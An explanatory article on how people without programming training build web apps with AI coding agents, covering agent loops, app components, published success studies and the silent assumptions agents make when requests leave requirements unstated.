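# How non-programmers build software with AI coding agents, and the assumptions they do not see

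## What is involved in building software without reading its code?

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and edits files, runs commands and tests, and carries out many steps from a single instruction. The instruction can be in ordinary language, so a person who has never programmed can describe a program and get one that runs. Lovable, a company that sells such a service, estimates in its beginner's guide, *Quick start*, that a first published app takes about ten minutes of hands-on time. A non-technical user is a person without programming training who has software built by describing it. The label refers only to programming, so a surgeon who makes a scheduling tool this way is a non-technical user but may know more about scheduling operations than any programmer.

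Building software by prompting a model (giving it instructions in plain words) and trying out the result, with little or no reading of the code, is commonly called vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer and a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described accepting every change the model proposed, no longer reading the "diffs" (the lists of altered lines), and pasting error messages back in without comment. If a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a short essay that reprints the post, identifies "forget that the code even exists" as the key phrase and attributes both the usefulness and the limits of the method to it.

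Karpathy could have read the code but chose not to, and he recommended the method only for "throwaway weekend projects". Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, call this stance "material disengagement", in which the programmer deliberately stops handling the code and directs an AI that handles it. They analysed about eight and a half hours of video of people vibe coding, all of whom had programming expertise. These programmers still skimmed the code, edited parts by hand and used their training to judge when to step in. Sarkar and Drosos conclude that vibe coding shifts programming skill to other tasks and does not remove the need for it, but this finding is limited to programmers, since non-technical users have no such skill to shift.

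The term has also spread well beyond Karpathy's meaning. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) needed two definitions for their review of 266 sources, *Vibe Coding in Software Development*. In the minimum definition, a person says what they want mainly in natural language, and one or more language models write the code and revise it as the conversation goes on. The stricter definition adds that the person reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects the result mainly by how it behaves. Several programmers want to keep the name for the stricter sense. Willison (2025) argued that code a person has reviewed, tested and understood is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line. *Vibe Coding* proposes "agentic programming" for that more careful work, and Karpathy later offered "agentic engineering", according to McGill Delve's *Agentic engineering solves the vibe coding problem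 in workplaces*.

The definition matters when reading the research, because a study of "vibe coding" may have observed professionals who check everything. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers mostly do work that way, using plans and close supervision. Non-technical users fall under the strict definition whether they want to or not.

### App builders and agents made for programmers

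*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for fellow clinicians with little or no coding experience, describes three ways to build software with AI. The first is to ask a general chatbot for code, then copy the code into a separate program and run it there. The second is to use an integrated platform in the browser, such as Lovable or Replit. The third is to use an agentic tool such as Claude Code, which plans and carries out long tasks by itself and which Ong and colleagues think best suits experienced developers.

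App-building platforms now contain coding agents too, so the products differ mainly in what surrounds the agent. An app builder combines a coding agent with ready-made hosting, a database and user accounts. Replit tells customers that they need no code or technical knowledge, because its agent writes the code, sets up the infrastructure, tests the result and handles everything up to publication. An agent made for programmers runs in a programmer's working environment. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code runs in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. It can read the files in the folder where the user starts it and run any command the user could run. Anthropic also offers it through a desktop app and a website, so using the terminal is no longer required. Still, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe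 Coding*, excluded tools that work inside a code editor from their study of lay creators, reasoning that lay creators may not be able to use them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction, placing professionals in editors and terminals and non-programmers on conversational platforms, and adds that only the professionals are well placed to inspect what they get.

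### From a sentence to a running app

Suppose a physiotherapist opens an app builder and asks for "an app where clients book appointments and I keep notes on them". The request is ordinary enough. OpenAI's directory entry for Lovable suggests nearly the same thing as a sample prompt, an appointment booking app for a small clinic.

The model receives much more than that sentence. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. A program around the model, known as the harness, assembles the full prompt from the product's general instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a note on which folders it may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a description of the computer it is running on. The user's message comes last. App builders add their own material. Lovable, for example,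 adds a "memory" that the service saves from earlier conversations without the user writing it down.

The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can go on for hundreds of calls. It stops when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call, and control returns to the user.

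For the physiotherapist's app, the agent might sketch a plan, write the files for a booking page and a notes page, and set up tables to hold the records. When it starts the app, the app crashes because one file refers to a "bookings" table that another file has named "appointments". The error text goes back into the prompt, the agent corrects the name and restarts the app, and this time the page loads. The agent then reports that the booking app is ready. The physiotherapist may have seen a progress list go by, but did not need to hear about a crash of this sort.

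Anthropic describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something it "believes works". Such tests can catch a crash or a button that does nothing. But if the agent also writes the tests, it bases them on the same interpretation of the request that guided the edit, so they can all pass even if it misunderstood the user.

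In a long project, the conversation can outgrow the model's context window, which is the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may lose detailed instructions from early on. It advises putting lasting rules in a separate file that the agent loads at the start of each session. This is easy for a programmer, but a newcomer first has to learn that such a file exists.

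The user's work is simpler. In Lovable's guide, the user describes the app, watches a first version appear in a preview, asks for one change at a time, and clicks every button and link before publishing. Publishing puts a snapshot of the app at a public web address. Later changes appear only in the preview until the user publishes again, which Lovable calls the most common surprise for new users. At each step, the user judges the app by how it looks and how it responds to clicks.

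### The parts of a web app, and which of them show

A web app is a program that people use through a browser. The frontend is the part shown in the browser, including pages, buttons and forms. The backend is the program that processes users' requests on a server, a computer that the hosting company keeps running. The database stores records in tables, with one row for each appointment, for example. User accounts let the app identify who is making each request. An access rule determines who may read or change which data; Lovable's glossary gives the example "users can only read their own orders".

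| Part | What it does in the physiotherapist's app | What the physiotherapist can see without reading code |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Shows the booking page and the notes page | Everything that appears on the screens they visit |
| Backend | Saves a booking after someone presses the button | Its effects, such as a confirmation |
| Database | Keeps the appointments and the notes | The rows, if the app builder offers a view of the tables |
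| User accounts | Tell the app who has signed in | The sign-in page |
| Access rules | Decide who can get at the notes | Little: the rules are in database code, and their effect shows only when somebody else tries to get in |

The frontend runs on the visitor's own machine, where the visitor can inspect and change it. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2024) therefore state that "The frontend is untrusted", and Lovable's *Security best practices* tells builders never to let frontend code make a security decision. Suppose the physiotherapist's app hides the notes page from clients only by leaving the link off their screens. A client with some technical knowledge could still send the server a request for the notes, and only a check on the server or a rule in the database would refuse it. The app can look the same whether or not that protection exists.

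Lovable sets up basic access rules automatically and lets users inspect each one. It advises them to review the rules before real data exists. It also notes that some backend code has privileged access that bypasses the rules, so this code must check permissions itself. The advice is sound, but it assumes that users can tell a good rule from a bad one.

People who are not programmers have made software before, mostly in spreadsheets. Ong and colleagues compare vibe coding to the arrival of the personal computer, when people built spreadsheets for the family budget and small databases for their businesses because they knew the problem best and finally had the tools. The comparison fits people's motives better than it fits their control over the result. Someone who types a formula to add 20 percent tax may get it wrong, but they chose the rate and the cells, and they can click on the result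 to see the formula again. The physiotherapist wrote only a one-sentence request, and the agent wrote all the code.

### Requirements, defaults and silent assumptions

A requirement is something the software must do, or must never do, to serve its purpose. The physiotherapist's sentence includes two of them, that clients can book and that the physiotherapist can keep notes. The physiotherapist has either not stated any others or not thought of them yet.

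Clients have always given human programmers incomplete requirements. *AI for software engineering* (2025) ranks stating requirements among the hardest parts of software engineering, and points out that people got by with incomplete and even slightly wrong ones because they could count on programmers to apply common sense. According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), developers ran into missing requirements while writing the code and filled them in as they went. As AI takes over the writing, developers have fewer chances to notice these gaps, and in the physiotherapist's case there is no developer to notice them. The paper also notes that AI makes it easier to build a prototype, which lets people find out what they need by looking at it. Ong and colleagues similarly found in their own practice that even a rudimentary working version exposed problems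 that a drawing could not. Prototypes help most with requirements whose absence is visible on a screen.

An underspecified request is one that several different programs would satisfy, only some of which the user would accept. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the request and its context together do not settle what the agent should do. Context matters because the same request could be clear enough to an agent that has the clinic's existing booking policy and underspecified to one that has only the request. Underspecification is not a mistake on the user's part. Replit's *Build with Agent* tells users that a request need not describe every implementation detail, and a physiotherapist would not want to choose file names. But the agent has to settle every open decision before the app can run, and the decisions that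 matter to the clinic are mixed in with those that don't.

Many of these choices are left to a default, which is what an agent or app-building tool uses when nobody specifies otherwise. In apps on Lovable's built-in backend, visitors sign in by email unless the person building the app asks for something else, and uploaded files are private. Other choices depend on the prompt. Shin and colleagues observe that a model given a vague request makes assumptions to turn it into a layout, a colour scheme, specific content and a set of technologies. The six tools they tried differed in how much information they gave the user about these assumptions. ChatGPT's Canvas feature gave a one-line overview of the finished website, while Lovable showed several lines of planning beforehand and a longer description afterwards.

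A silent assumption is a choice that the request left open and that the agent makes without reporting it in a form the user can notice and judge. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied agents that write research reports, but its classification of their behaviour also applies to coding agents. Given an underspecified request, an agent may ask a clarifying question to settle a requirement before acting on it, state an assumption and go ahead, or go ahead with no sign of having noticed a gap. The last of these is the clearest case of a silent assumption.

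A non-technical user, though, can miss an assumption even when the agent states it. Suppose the closing message for the booking app includes the line "timestamps persisted in UTC, rendered in the server locale". A programmer would recognise this as a decision about which clock time a client sees next to an appointment, and might object to it. The physiotherapist would see only a line of jargon under the news that the app is ready.

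## Who builds software this way, and how often do they succeed?

Most of the figures that app builders publish count projects, not people. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports more than 60 million projects between the service's launch in November 2024 and August 2026. Verna, the company's growth lead, reports in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026) that by November 2026 users were starting 1.2 million new projects a week, and apps built on Lovable were receiving over a billion visits a month. For Replit, Abdulhussein (2026), in *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*, reports "hundreds of millions of projects", without separating those built by an agent from those written by hand. User counts for Replit are older. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, quote a company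 figure of more than 40 million users and a 2025 claim by Replit's chief executive that 75 percent of customers never write a line of code.

A project counts as soon as a user starts it, so someone who tries three versions of a booking app and keeps none adds three to the total. Lovable's August figures work out to about 15 visits per project per month. A few popular apps probably attract much of that traffic, so many projects may have hardly any visitors besides their makers.

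Lovable has also described its users in a report covering January 2025 to May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees*, 80 percent call themselves non-technical, and nearly two-thirds come from outside the technology industry, from fields such as education, retail, finance and healthcare. Founders, designers and salespeople are the fastest-growing groups. In Lovable's survey, eight in ten respondents said they intend to make money from what they build, and over half said they were building a business. The Next Web cautions that the figures are unaudited and that a survey of active users over-represents enthusiasts. Because users classified themselves, the non-technical group may also include people such as designers who know a fair amount about how web pages work.

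Some people build software this way inside large companies. Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin said in September 2026 that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use the service, often after staff found it themselves, as Constantin reported in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* (2026). Lovable says it has "reached employees" at these companies, which doesn't necessarily mean the companies chose it. Other projects are much smaller. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an app for managing school trips, built by someone with no software background. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders and found that the non-developers were drawn mainly by the chance to make software at all.

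### Programming background and knowledge of the task

None of these counts measures whether the apps work. The largest body of evidence on success comes from Claude Code, a tool made for programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It excludes automated runs and sessions inside other companies' code editors. To protect privacy, no researcher read individual conversations. A Claude model labelled each transcript, and the researchers worked with totals.

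The model inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and mentions of legal filings or clinical data. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. It could infer an occupation in about 70 percent of sessions.

Separately, the model rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python rates as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles a month-end case.

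The two labels distinguish between lacking a programming background and not knowing the subject of the task. The physiotherapist with the booking app has no programming background but knows a good deal about appointments.

| Group of sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions that changed code | 34% | 89% |
| All other occupations, sessions that changed code | 29% | 88% |
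| Users rated novice at the task | 15% | 77% |
| Users rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

"Verified" success, the stricter measure, requires some evidence in the transcript beyond the model's own judgment. Occupation made a small difference on this measure. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Software workers and everyone else both improved over the seven months, and the gap between them stayed at about five points.

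Expertise made a larger difference, and most of that difference was between novice and intermediate. The researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Among sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, 19 percent of those rated novice ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent of the rest. Anthropic concludes that knowing the subject matters more than being able to write code, and that a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit.

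This is encouraging for the physiotherapist, but occupation is a poor guide to whether someone can program. A biologist who writes analysis scripts every week is counted as a scientist but may be a capable programmer, and people from any profession who choose a tool like Claude Code are probably more technical than their colleagues. The 29 percent is therefore a rate for people whose job is not software, many of whom may have technical skills.

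The expertise rating has a similar problem because it measures knowledge of the task, and in many sessions the task is software engineering. Anthropic's example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of a codebase and its technical environment. The higher success rate of "experts" therefore reflects a mixture of people who know a field such as accounting and programmers who know their codebase, and the published rates do not separate the two groups.

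The finding may also be partly circular, because the expertise rating and the measure of success come from the same transcript. Asking Claude to verify things raises a user's rating, and it also tends to produce the passing tests that count as evidence of success. A session that goes badly, with Claude repeatedly correcting the user, could lower both the rating and the measured success. The difference between 15 and 28 percent is too large to dismiss easily, but these problems make it weaker evidence about subject knowledge than the headline suggests.

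### Who makes the decisions

The same study estimated how users and the agent divide the decisions. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as planning or execution. Planning decisions set the goal, the general approach and the standard for calling the work finished, while execution decisions settle the details of files, code and commands. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

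By this count, though, the agent still made about three in ten of the decisions about what to do, even though most users whose occupation was known probably worked with software. The line between "what" and "how" is also blurry where a non-technical user needs it to be clear. For example, whether one client can open another client's notes is a requirement of the physiotherapist's app, but an agent may decide it in a line of code that looks like part of the "how".

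Users who know the task give the agent more work at a time. In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. The gap remained within each kind of work. Precise direction evidently lets the agent do more before it needs the user again, but it also leaves the user more to check.

### What a successful session can hide

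Anthropic's researchers could not ask users whether they got what they wanted, so they used an AI model to classify each session from its transcript as a success, partial success or failure. They excluded the roughly 8 percent of sessions with no clear goal. They counted a success as verified only if the transcript also contained at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, a commit (saved work) that matched the task, or the user's explicit approval.

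Suppose the physiotherapist needs fifteen minutes between clients to write up notes but never tells the agent. The agent allows back-to-back bookings, writes tests confirming that no two appointments overlap, and saves the work after the tests pass. The physiotherapist books one trial appointment, sees the confirmation and types "perfect, thank you". All three signs are present, so the session would very likely count as a verified success. The problem appears on the first fully booked day, long after the transcript ends.

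The measure can also undercount success. Someone who gets what they need may close the window without saving a commit or thanking anyone. This helps explain why verified success is so much rarer than partial success, and it means that the 29 percent figure does not imply that 71 percent of people outside software failed. Undercounting may also account for some of the gap between occupations, since programmers habitually save commits and run tests. Similarly, Anthropic suggests that managers may score high partly because they readily confirm that they got what they asked for.

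A user's approval is weaker evidence of success when the user cannot notice the software's faults. A programmer who approves a booking app may have checked how it stores the notes, while the physiotherapist has looked only at the screens. If non-technical users overlook more faults, their sessions will look more successful than they are, and the true gap with programmers could be wider than five points. The study cannot settle this because it has no data on whether anyone went on to use the software or threw it away.

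### Skills that go with a better app

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su avoided this problem by having someone other than the builder grade each app. In a Zurich laboratory, 100 university students, aged 25 on average, each spent an hour and three-quarters on tests and building tasks. They worked on a purpose-built platform with a chat box on one side and the running app on the other. The platform hid all the code, even blurring the text that streamed past while the model was writing.

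The researchers did not give the students a written specification, because the students could have pasted it straight into the chat. Instead, the students explored a sample app and then had to get the agent, Claude Sonnet 4, to copy it or add features to it. Eight outside experts proposed and rated candidate tasks, from which the researchers drew two realistic ones. The researchers added a third with deliberately meaningless labels, so that the model could not guess the app's purpose from a phrase like "meal planner". One researcher then scored every feature without knowing whose app it was.

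The average score was 0.45 out of 1, and the best student reached 0.83. Several students ran out of time when close to a correct solution, so the scores partly measure speed. They are still a useful contrast to success rates based on transcripts, because students lost marks for a missing feature whether or not they noticed it was missing.

The students also took a short test of computer science, a test of general reasoning, and a writing test in which they explained a technical concept to a reader outside their field. Thorgeirsson and colleagues calculated the correlation (*r*) between each result and the building score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Computer science achievement had the strongest correlation (*r* = 0.39), followed by reasoning (0.35) and writing (0.29). After they controlled for reasoning, the correlation fell to 0.28 for computer science,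 which was still statistically significant, and to 0.19 for writing, which was not. Computer science and writing together accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in building scores, leaving most of it unexplained.

Computer science helped even though nobody could see any code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that it may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them the vocabulary to describe what they want. Students who wrote clearer prompts tended to build better apps (*r* = 0.48), and prompt quality statistically accounted for about half of the link between writing skill and app quality. Practice with AI did not seem to be the explanation, because more frequent users of language models did slightly worse. All of these are correlations from a single session, so they cannot show that a computer science course would make anyone better at vibe coding.

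This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a programming background mattered little, possibly because the two studies made different comparisons. Anthropic compared people in different occupations who had chosen their own tasks and knew why they wanted the software. The Zurich students differed in tested knowledge of computing and had to reproduce somebody else's app, so they had little chance to benefit from knowing a subject well. It seems quite possible that knowledge of computing and knowledge of the subject both help, and that each study was well suited to detecting only one of them.

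The laboratory study is only a partial guide to how non-technical users fare. Every student had already passed an introductory computer science course and used AI for programming, so none was a true beginner. The apps ran entirely in the browser, with no server, so the students didn't have to think about who could read whose data. They could also see the finished product before they began. The physiotherapist has no sample app to explore and has to work out what the booking app should do as well as how to describe it.

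### Beginners at work

Observational studies of beginners building their own projects are small. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario et al., 2025) describes a one-day hackathon at a Brazilian public university, where 31 undergraduates in nine teams had about five hours between submitting an idea and presenting an app. Of the 27 who answered a survey afterwards, 19 considered their app functional, though 18 of them chose "mostly functional". Six called it partially functional and two said it did not work. Only three believed their app had no bugs.

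These are the makers' own opinions of nine apps. The hackathon also provides limited evidence about non-programmers, even though it welcomed beginners, because only four respondents came from outside computing courses. Gama and colleagues report that non-programmers in some cases delivered results comparable to those of programmers, but students from other fields worked in mixed teams, and nobody measured what each person could have built alone. One literature student later made a website independently. The clearest difference came after the first version, when teams made up entirely of computing students fixed bugs in the generated code by hand, which a non-technical user cannot do.

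*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding. Seven of them show somebody building software, and together those seven run for about 16 hours and include 254 prompts. Five of the seven builders were professional programmers and two had no formal training. The paper uses "rolling the dice" to mean repeating a request without adding new information, in the hope that the next attempt will work.

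One of the untrained builders spent nearly five hours on a web app without opening a single file. More than half of this person's 79 prompts contained copied error messages, including 31 in a row, over an hour, that contained nothing else. When two database operations interfered with each other, the builder proposed adding delays. A programmer would normally use a lock, which makes one operation wait for the other. A delay only makes a collision less likely, which can make the fault harder to find.

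Lack of training does not fully explain why builders repeated requests. A professional programmer making a 3D game did so in nearly 40 percent of prompts, about as often as the untrained builder of the web app. The programmer also never read the code and admitted to not knowing enough about game engines to give good instructions. The other untrained builder, who was making a phone app, repeated requests much less often. This builder did not read code either, but had a technical background that suited the project and could direct the AI to particular files. The pattern fits Anthropic's finding that knowing the task matters more than a person's profession. However, it rests on three people performing for an audience using 2025 tools, and Chou and colleagues did not measure how well the finished software worked.

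All seven builders accepted or refined the first version the AI gave them and did not ask for alternatives. Many worked out what they wanted only after seeing what they had got. This is a sensible way to explore an idea, but it gives the first version a lot of influence. A choice the agent made at the start is likely to survive unless it causes visible trouble. One untrained builder, who made videos about 30 and 60 days of vibe coding, had believed the project was a mobile app and found out that "apparently, this is a website".

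## How does a coding agent settle what the user did not say?

The builder who found out late that their phone app was really a website had run into an unstated choice. A model writes code a small piece at a time, and each piece is what its training makes likely given the text so far. Code that saves an appointment has to save it somewhere, in some format and under somebody's name, even if the user mentioned none of these. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, points out that a request that settled every such question would already be the program, and that the finished code does not mark where the model had to choose.

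### Where the choice comes from

The request for the physiotherapist's app specifies only that clients book appointments, not how they sign in. A passing remark earlier in the conversation, such as "most of my clients are over seventy", could lead the agent to choose an emailed link instead of a password. The agent can also use a preference from an earlier session if the tool has saved it.

The tool's own instructions also influence the agent's choices, and the user normally never sees them. An app builder's instructions may name a particular database and sign-in service, and its starter template may already contain a sign-in page. In that case the tool's makers made these choices before the physiotherapist typed anything. The instructions also affect how much the agent does. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, notes that agents may recognise an unstated requirement and still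 skip it. Many harnesses include instructions to make minimal changes, and training that scores agents by tests gives no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover.

The agent can also fill gaps using the files already in the project. A large project does not fit into the model's context window, so, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes, the system retrieves only the material that looks most relevant. An existing sign-in page can guide the new code only if the system retrieves it.

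When none of this settles the question, the model falls back on patterns common in its training data. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this fallback in *Precedent or Intent?* by asking four agents, two with Anthropic models and two with OpenAI models, to add a function to a small task-management program. Six details could each be handled in two equally good ways, such as sending a task's number as the number 1 or as the text "1". When the project contained no example to copy, the agents made the same choice on a given detail in 359 of 360 runs, usually the most direct way to write it. The usual choice was the same for both companies' models on all six details. These are small technical details, but the agreement suggests that trying a second tool is a weak way to discover what the first one assumed.

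### How one choice steers the next

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the existing code so that it consistently did the opposite of what the agents did by default. The agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. This is less surprising because their instructions had asked them to respect the project's conventions. But in four real open-source projects, the agents had no guidance on how to handle errors, and they copied the neighbouring code's approach in all 945 results that worked and could be classified.

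A default that the agent picks early becomes a convention of the project. Code rarely records why it was written a certain way, so the agent can't tell a deliberate choice from an accidental one. Suppose the first version of a physiotherapist's booking app identifies each client by email address. The notes page, the reminders and the search box will probably do the same. When a couple who share an email address both want appointments, the physiotherapist asks for what sounds like a small fix, but the agent has to change every part of the app that assumes each client has a different address.

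This influence is much weaker across different kinds of record. Agents adopted an alternative 96 percent of the time when three files dealing with the same kind of record supported it, but 4 percent of the time when the files dealt with a different kind. If the same holds in the clinic's app, an agent may not carry a sensible practice from the appointments code over to the notes code.

A written rule was much more effective than an example at getting the agent to go against the existing code. With neither, the agent did so in none of 60 runs. It did so in all 60 when its file of standing instructions contained a rule, but in only 38 of 60 when it was given a code sample with no stated priority. A user can therefore override a default with a single sentence, but only if they know the default exists.

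Even a written rule leaves open which cases it covers. A rule that "clients cannot see cancelled appointments," for example, may or may not extend to reminder emails. Mitsui recorded decisions as ordinary sentences and had two models write code that was supposed to follow them. Every failure to comply came from the model's own interpretation of which cases the sentence covered.

The wording of a prompt can also affect an agent's design decisions, even when that wording has nothing to do with them. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents choosing frameworks and infrastructure, often in seconds, with almost nobody reviewing these choices as design decisions. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) reports that Konrad, Adam and colleagues also showed that changing only a prompt's phrasing can produce structurally different systems for the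 same task.

### What kinds of gap a request leaves

Sometimes the user describes the usual case and leaves out the exceptions. For example, "Clients book appointments" doesn't cover the physiotherapist's holidays, clients who already owe for three missed visits, or children whose parents book for them.

Other gaps come from words with two meanings. The physiotherapist asked for "an app where clients book appointments and I keep notes on them", and "them" could refer to the clients or to the appointments. The app could therefore keep one running file for each client or a separate note for each visit. Both readings are reasonable, and the physiotherapist probably never noticed the ambiguity.

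A user's requests can also conflict. The user might later ask for clients to be able to book without creating an account and also to look up their own past appointments. The app cannot show those appointments safely without some way to recognise a returning client, so the agent must weaken one request or invent a compromise.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested three models on 378 short Python exercises and on versions deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They checked the code against the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three, solved 80 percent of the original tasks at the first attempt, but only 44 percent with ambiguous descriptions, 39 percent with incomplete ones and 13 percent with contradictory ones. Part of the drop comes from the method, because code that follows a different reading from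 the original author's counts as wrong even when the altered description fully supports that reading. Even so, a user whose ambiguous request was misread would still not get the program they meant.

The last kind of gap is a quality that people don't mention because they take it for granted, such as privacy, speed or the ability to recover from a mistake. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, the code that keeps a person signed in. A typical answer of under a dozen lines works in every ordinary test but makes at least five unstated choices. One is to scramble passwords with MD5, an outdated method that offers little protection if somebody steals the database. Another is to keep the list of signed-in users in temporary memory, so restarting the program signs everybody out.

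Wu counted such assumptions in 180 small programming tasks with ambiguous prompts. Every task had at least two, and the average was 3.8. That average is approximate because people checked the assumptions labelled in only 30 of the tasks. A booking app contains dozens of pieces of this size, so building one probably involves many more assumptions.

### Ten decisions in one sentence

The physiotherapist's request leaves the agent at least ten decisions, listed below. The defaults shown are plausible examples, not measured results, and a different tool or a slightly different wording of the request could lead to different defaults.

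| Decision | A likely default | A plausible alternative | Would the screen reveal the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the notes? | Only the account that wrote them | The client too, or a colleague covering a holiday | Only to somebody signed in as another person |
| Who can become a client? | Anyone who finds the web address | Only people the physiotherapist invites | Yes, on the sign-up page, which the physiotherapist may never visit |
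| How are appointments spaced? | One hour each, back to back | A fifteen-minute gap for writing notes | Yes, on the booking page |
| What if two clients book the same slot at the same moment? | The app checks that the slot is free, then saves, so both can get through | The database refuses the second booking | No, because one person testing alone cannot trigger it |
| When can a client cancel? | At any time before the appointment | Up to 24 hours before, then by phone only | Partly: the button is visible, but the missing deadline is not |
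| What does "delete" do? | Erases the record for good | Hides the record and keeps a copy | No, the entry disappears either way |
| What happens when the physiotherapist edits a note? | The new text replaces the old | The app keeps every earlier version | No, unless the physiotherapist looks for a history |
| Where does the app keep its data? | In the app builder's database, in a region the service selects | In a country the clinic specifies | No |
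| Whose clock do the times follow? | The clock of the device showing the page | The clinic's clock, wherever the client is | Only to a client in another time zone |
| How does a client learn that a booking worked? | A message on the page | An email, plus a reminder the day before | Yes, though it is easy to overlook an email that never comes |

How much a choice matters does not depend on how visible it is. Poor spacing between appointments could annoy the physiotherapist every day, but it shows on the booking page and one more prompt will fix it. If "delete" erases records permanently, that may not matter for a year, until a client asks for an old record that the clinic was obliged to keep. Changing the code then cannot bring the record back.

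Tests written by a model often leave the same decisions unchecked. Mitsui built 40 small tasks, each with one detail deliberately left open and two reference programs that handled it differently. Three models then wrote 600 sets of tests from the task descriptions. In 42.7 percent of the sets, every test gave the same result for both programs. Such a set of tests for the table would pass whether "delete" erased the record or hid it.

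### How often models guess right

Models guess many unstated requirements correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 20 requirements for each of three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products for sale. At least one human annotator considered each requirement important. The researchers wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements and checked the output against all 20, mostly with an AI judge that agreed with a human reviewer about 96 percent of the time.

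A requirement counted as guessed if the model met it in at least 98 percent of its answers without being told. The models guessed 41.1 percent of the unstated requirements. The rate was 70.7 percent for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9 percent for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it could spoil an activity. Formatting conventions suit nearly every answer, so models easily learn them in training, whereas whether a conditional requirement applies depends on the particular case.

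Conditions are also hard to discover by trial and error. Suppose a condition arises in 20 percent of cases and the model gets half of those wrong. Each random test booking then has a 10 percent chance of exposing the fault. A user would need 29 varied test bookings, more than most people make, for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The guesses were unstable too. How well a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. After a model update, performance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim.

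This instability affects an app differently from a chatbot. Once the agent has written a choice into code, a new model does not alter it. But the new model may choose differently when the user asks for another feature, or starts again from the same description and expects the same app. For example, it may leave out the confirmation step that an earlier model added before deleting a record.

Users can state more of their requirements, but Yang and colleagues found that models meet them less reliably when a prompt contains many. Models met a requirement stated on its own 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted. In about 11 percent of pairs, stating one lowered performance on the other by more than five percent. For instance, an explanation for beginners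 leaves less room to describe error handling. Models also missed requirements that had no apparent conflict, which the researchers attributed to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

The drop is per requirement, so a model given 19 requirements may still meet more in total than a model given one. Choosing which requirements to state can help. When a search program picked the most useful subset for Llama 3.3, average performance across all the requirements rose by 3.8 percentage points and the prompts became more than 40 percent shorter. The program tended to drop formatting rules, which the model follows anyway. The main experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025 and tested prose, not software, so the exact rates will not carry over to current coding agents. In a small case study on building websites, an agent given 25 coding rules met only 44 percent of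 them, and a much shorter list raised that slightly, to 47 percent.

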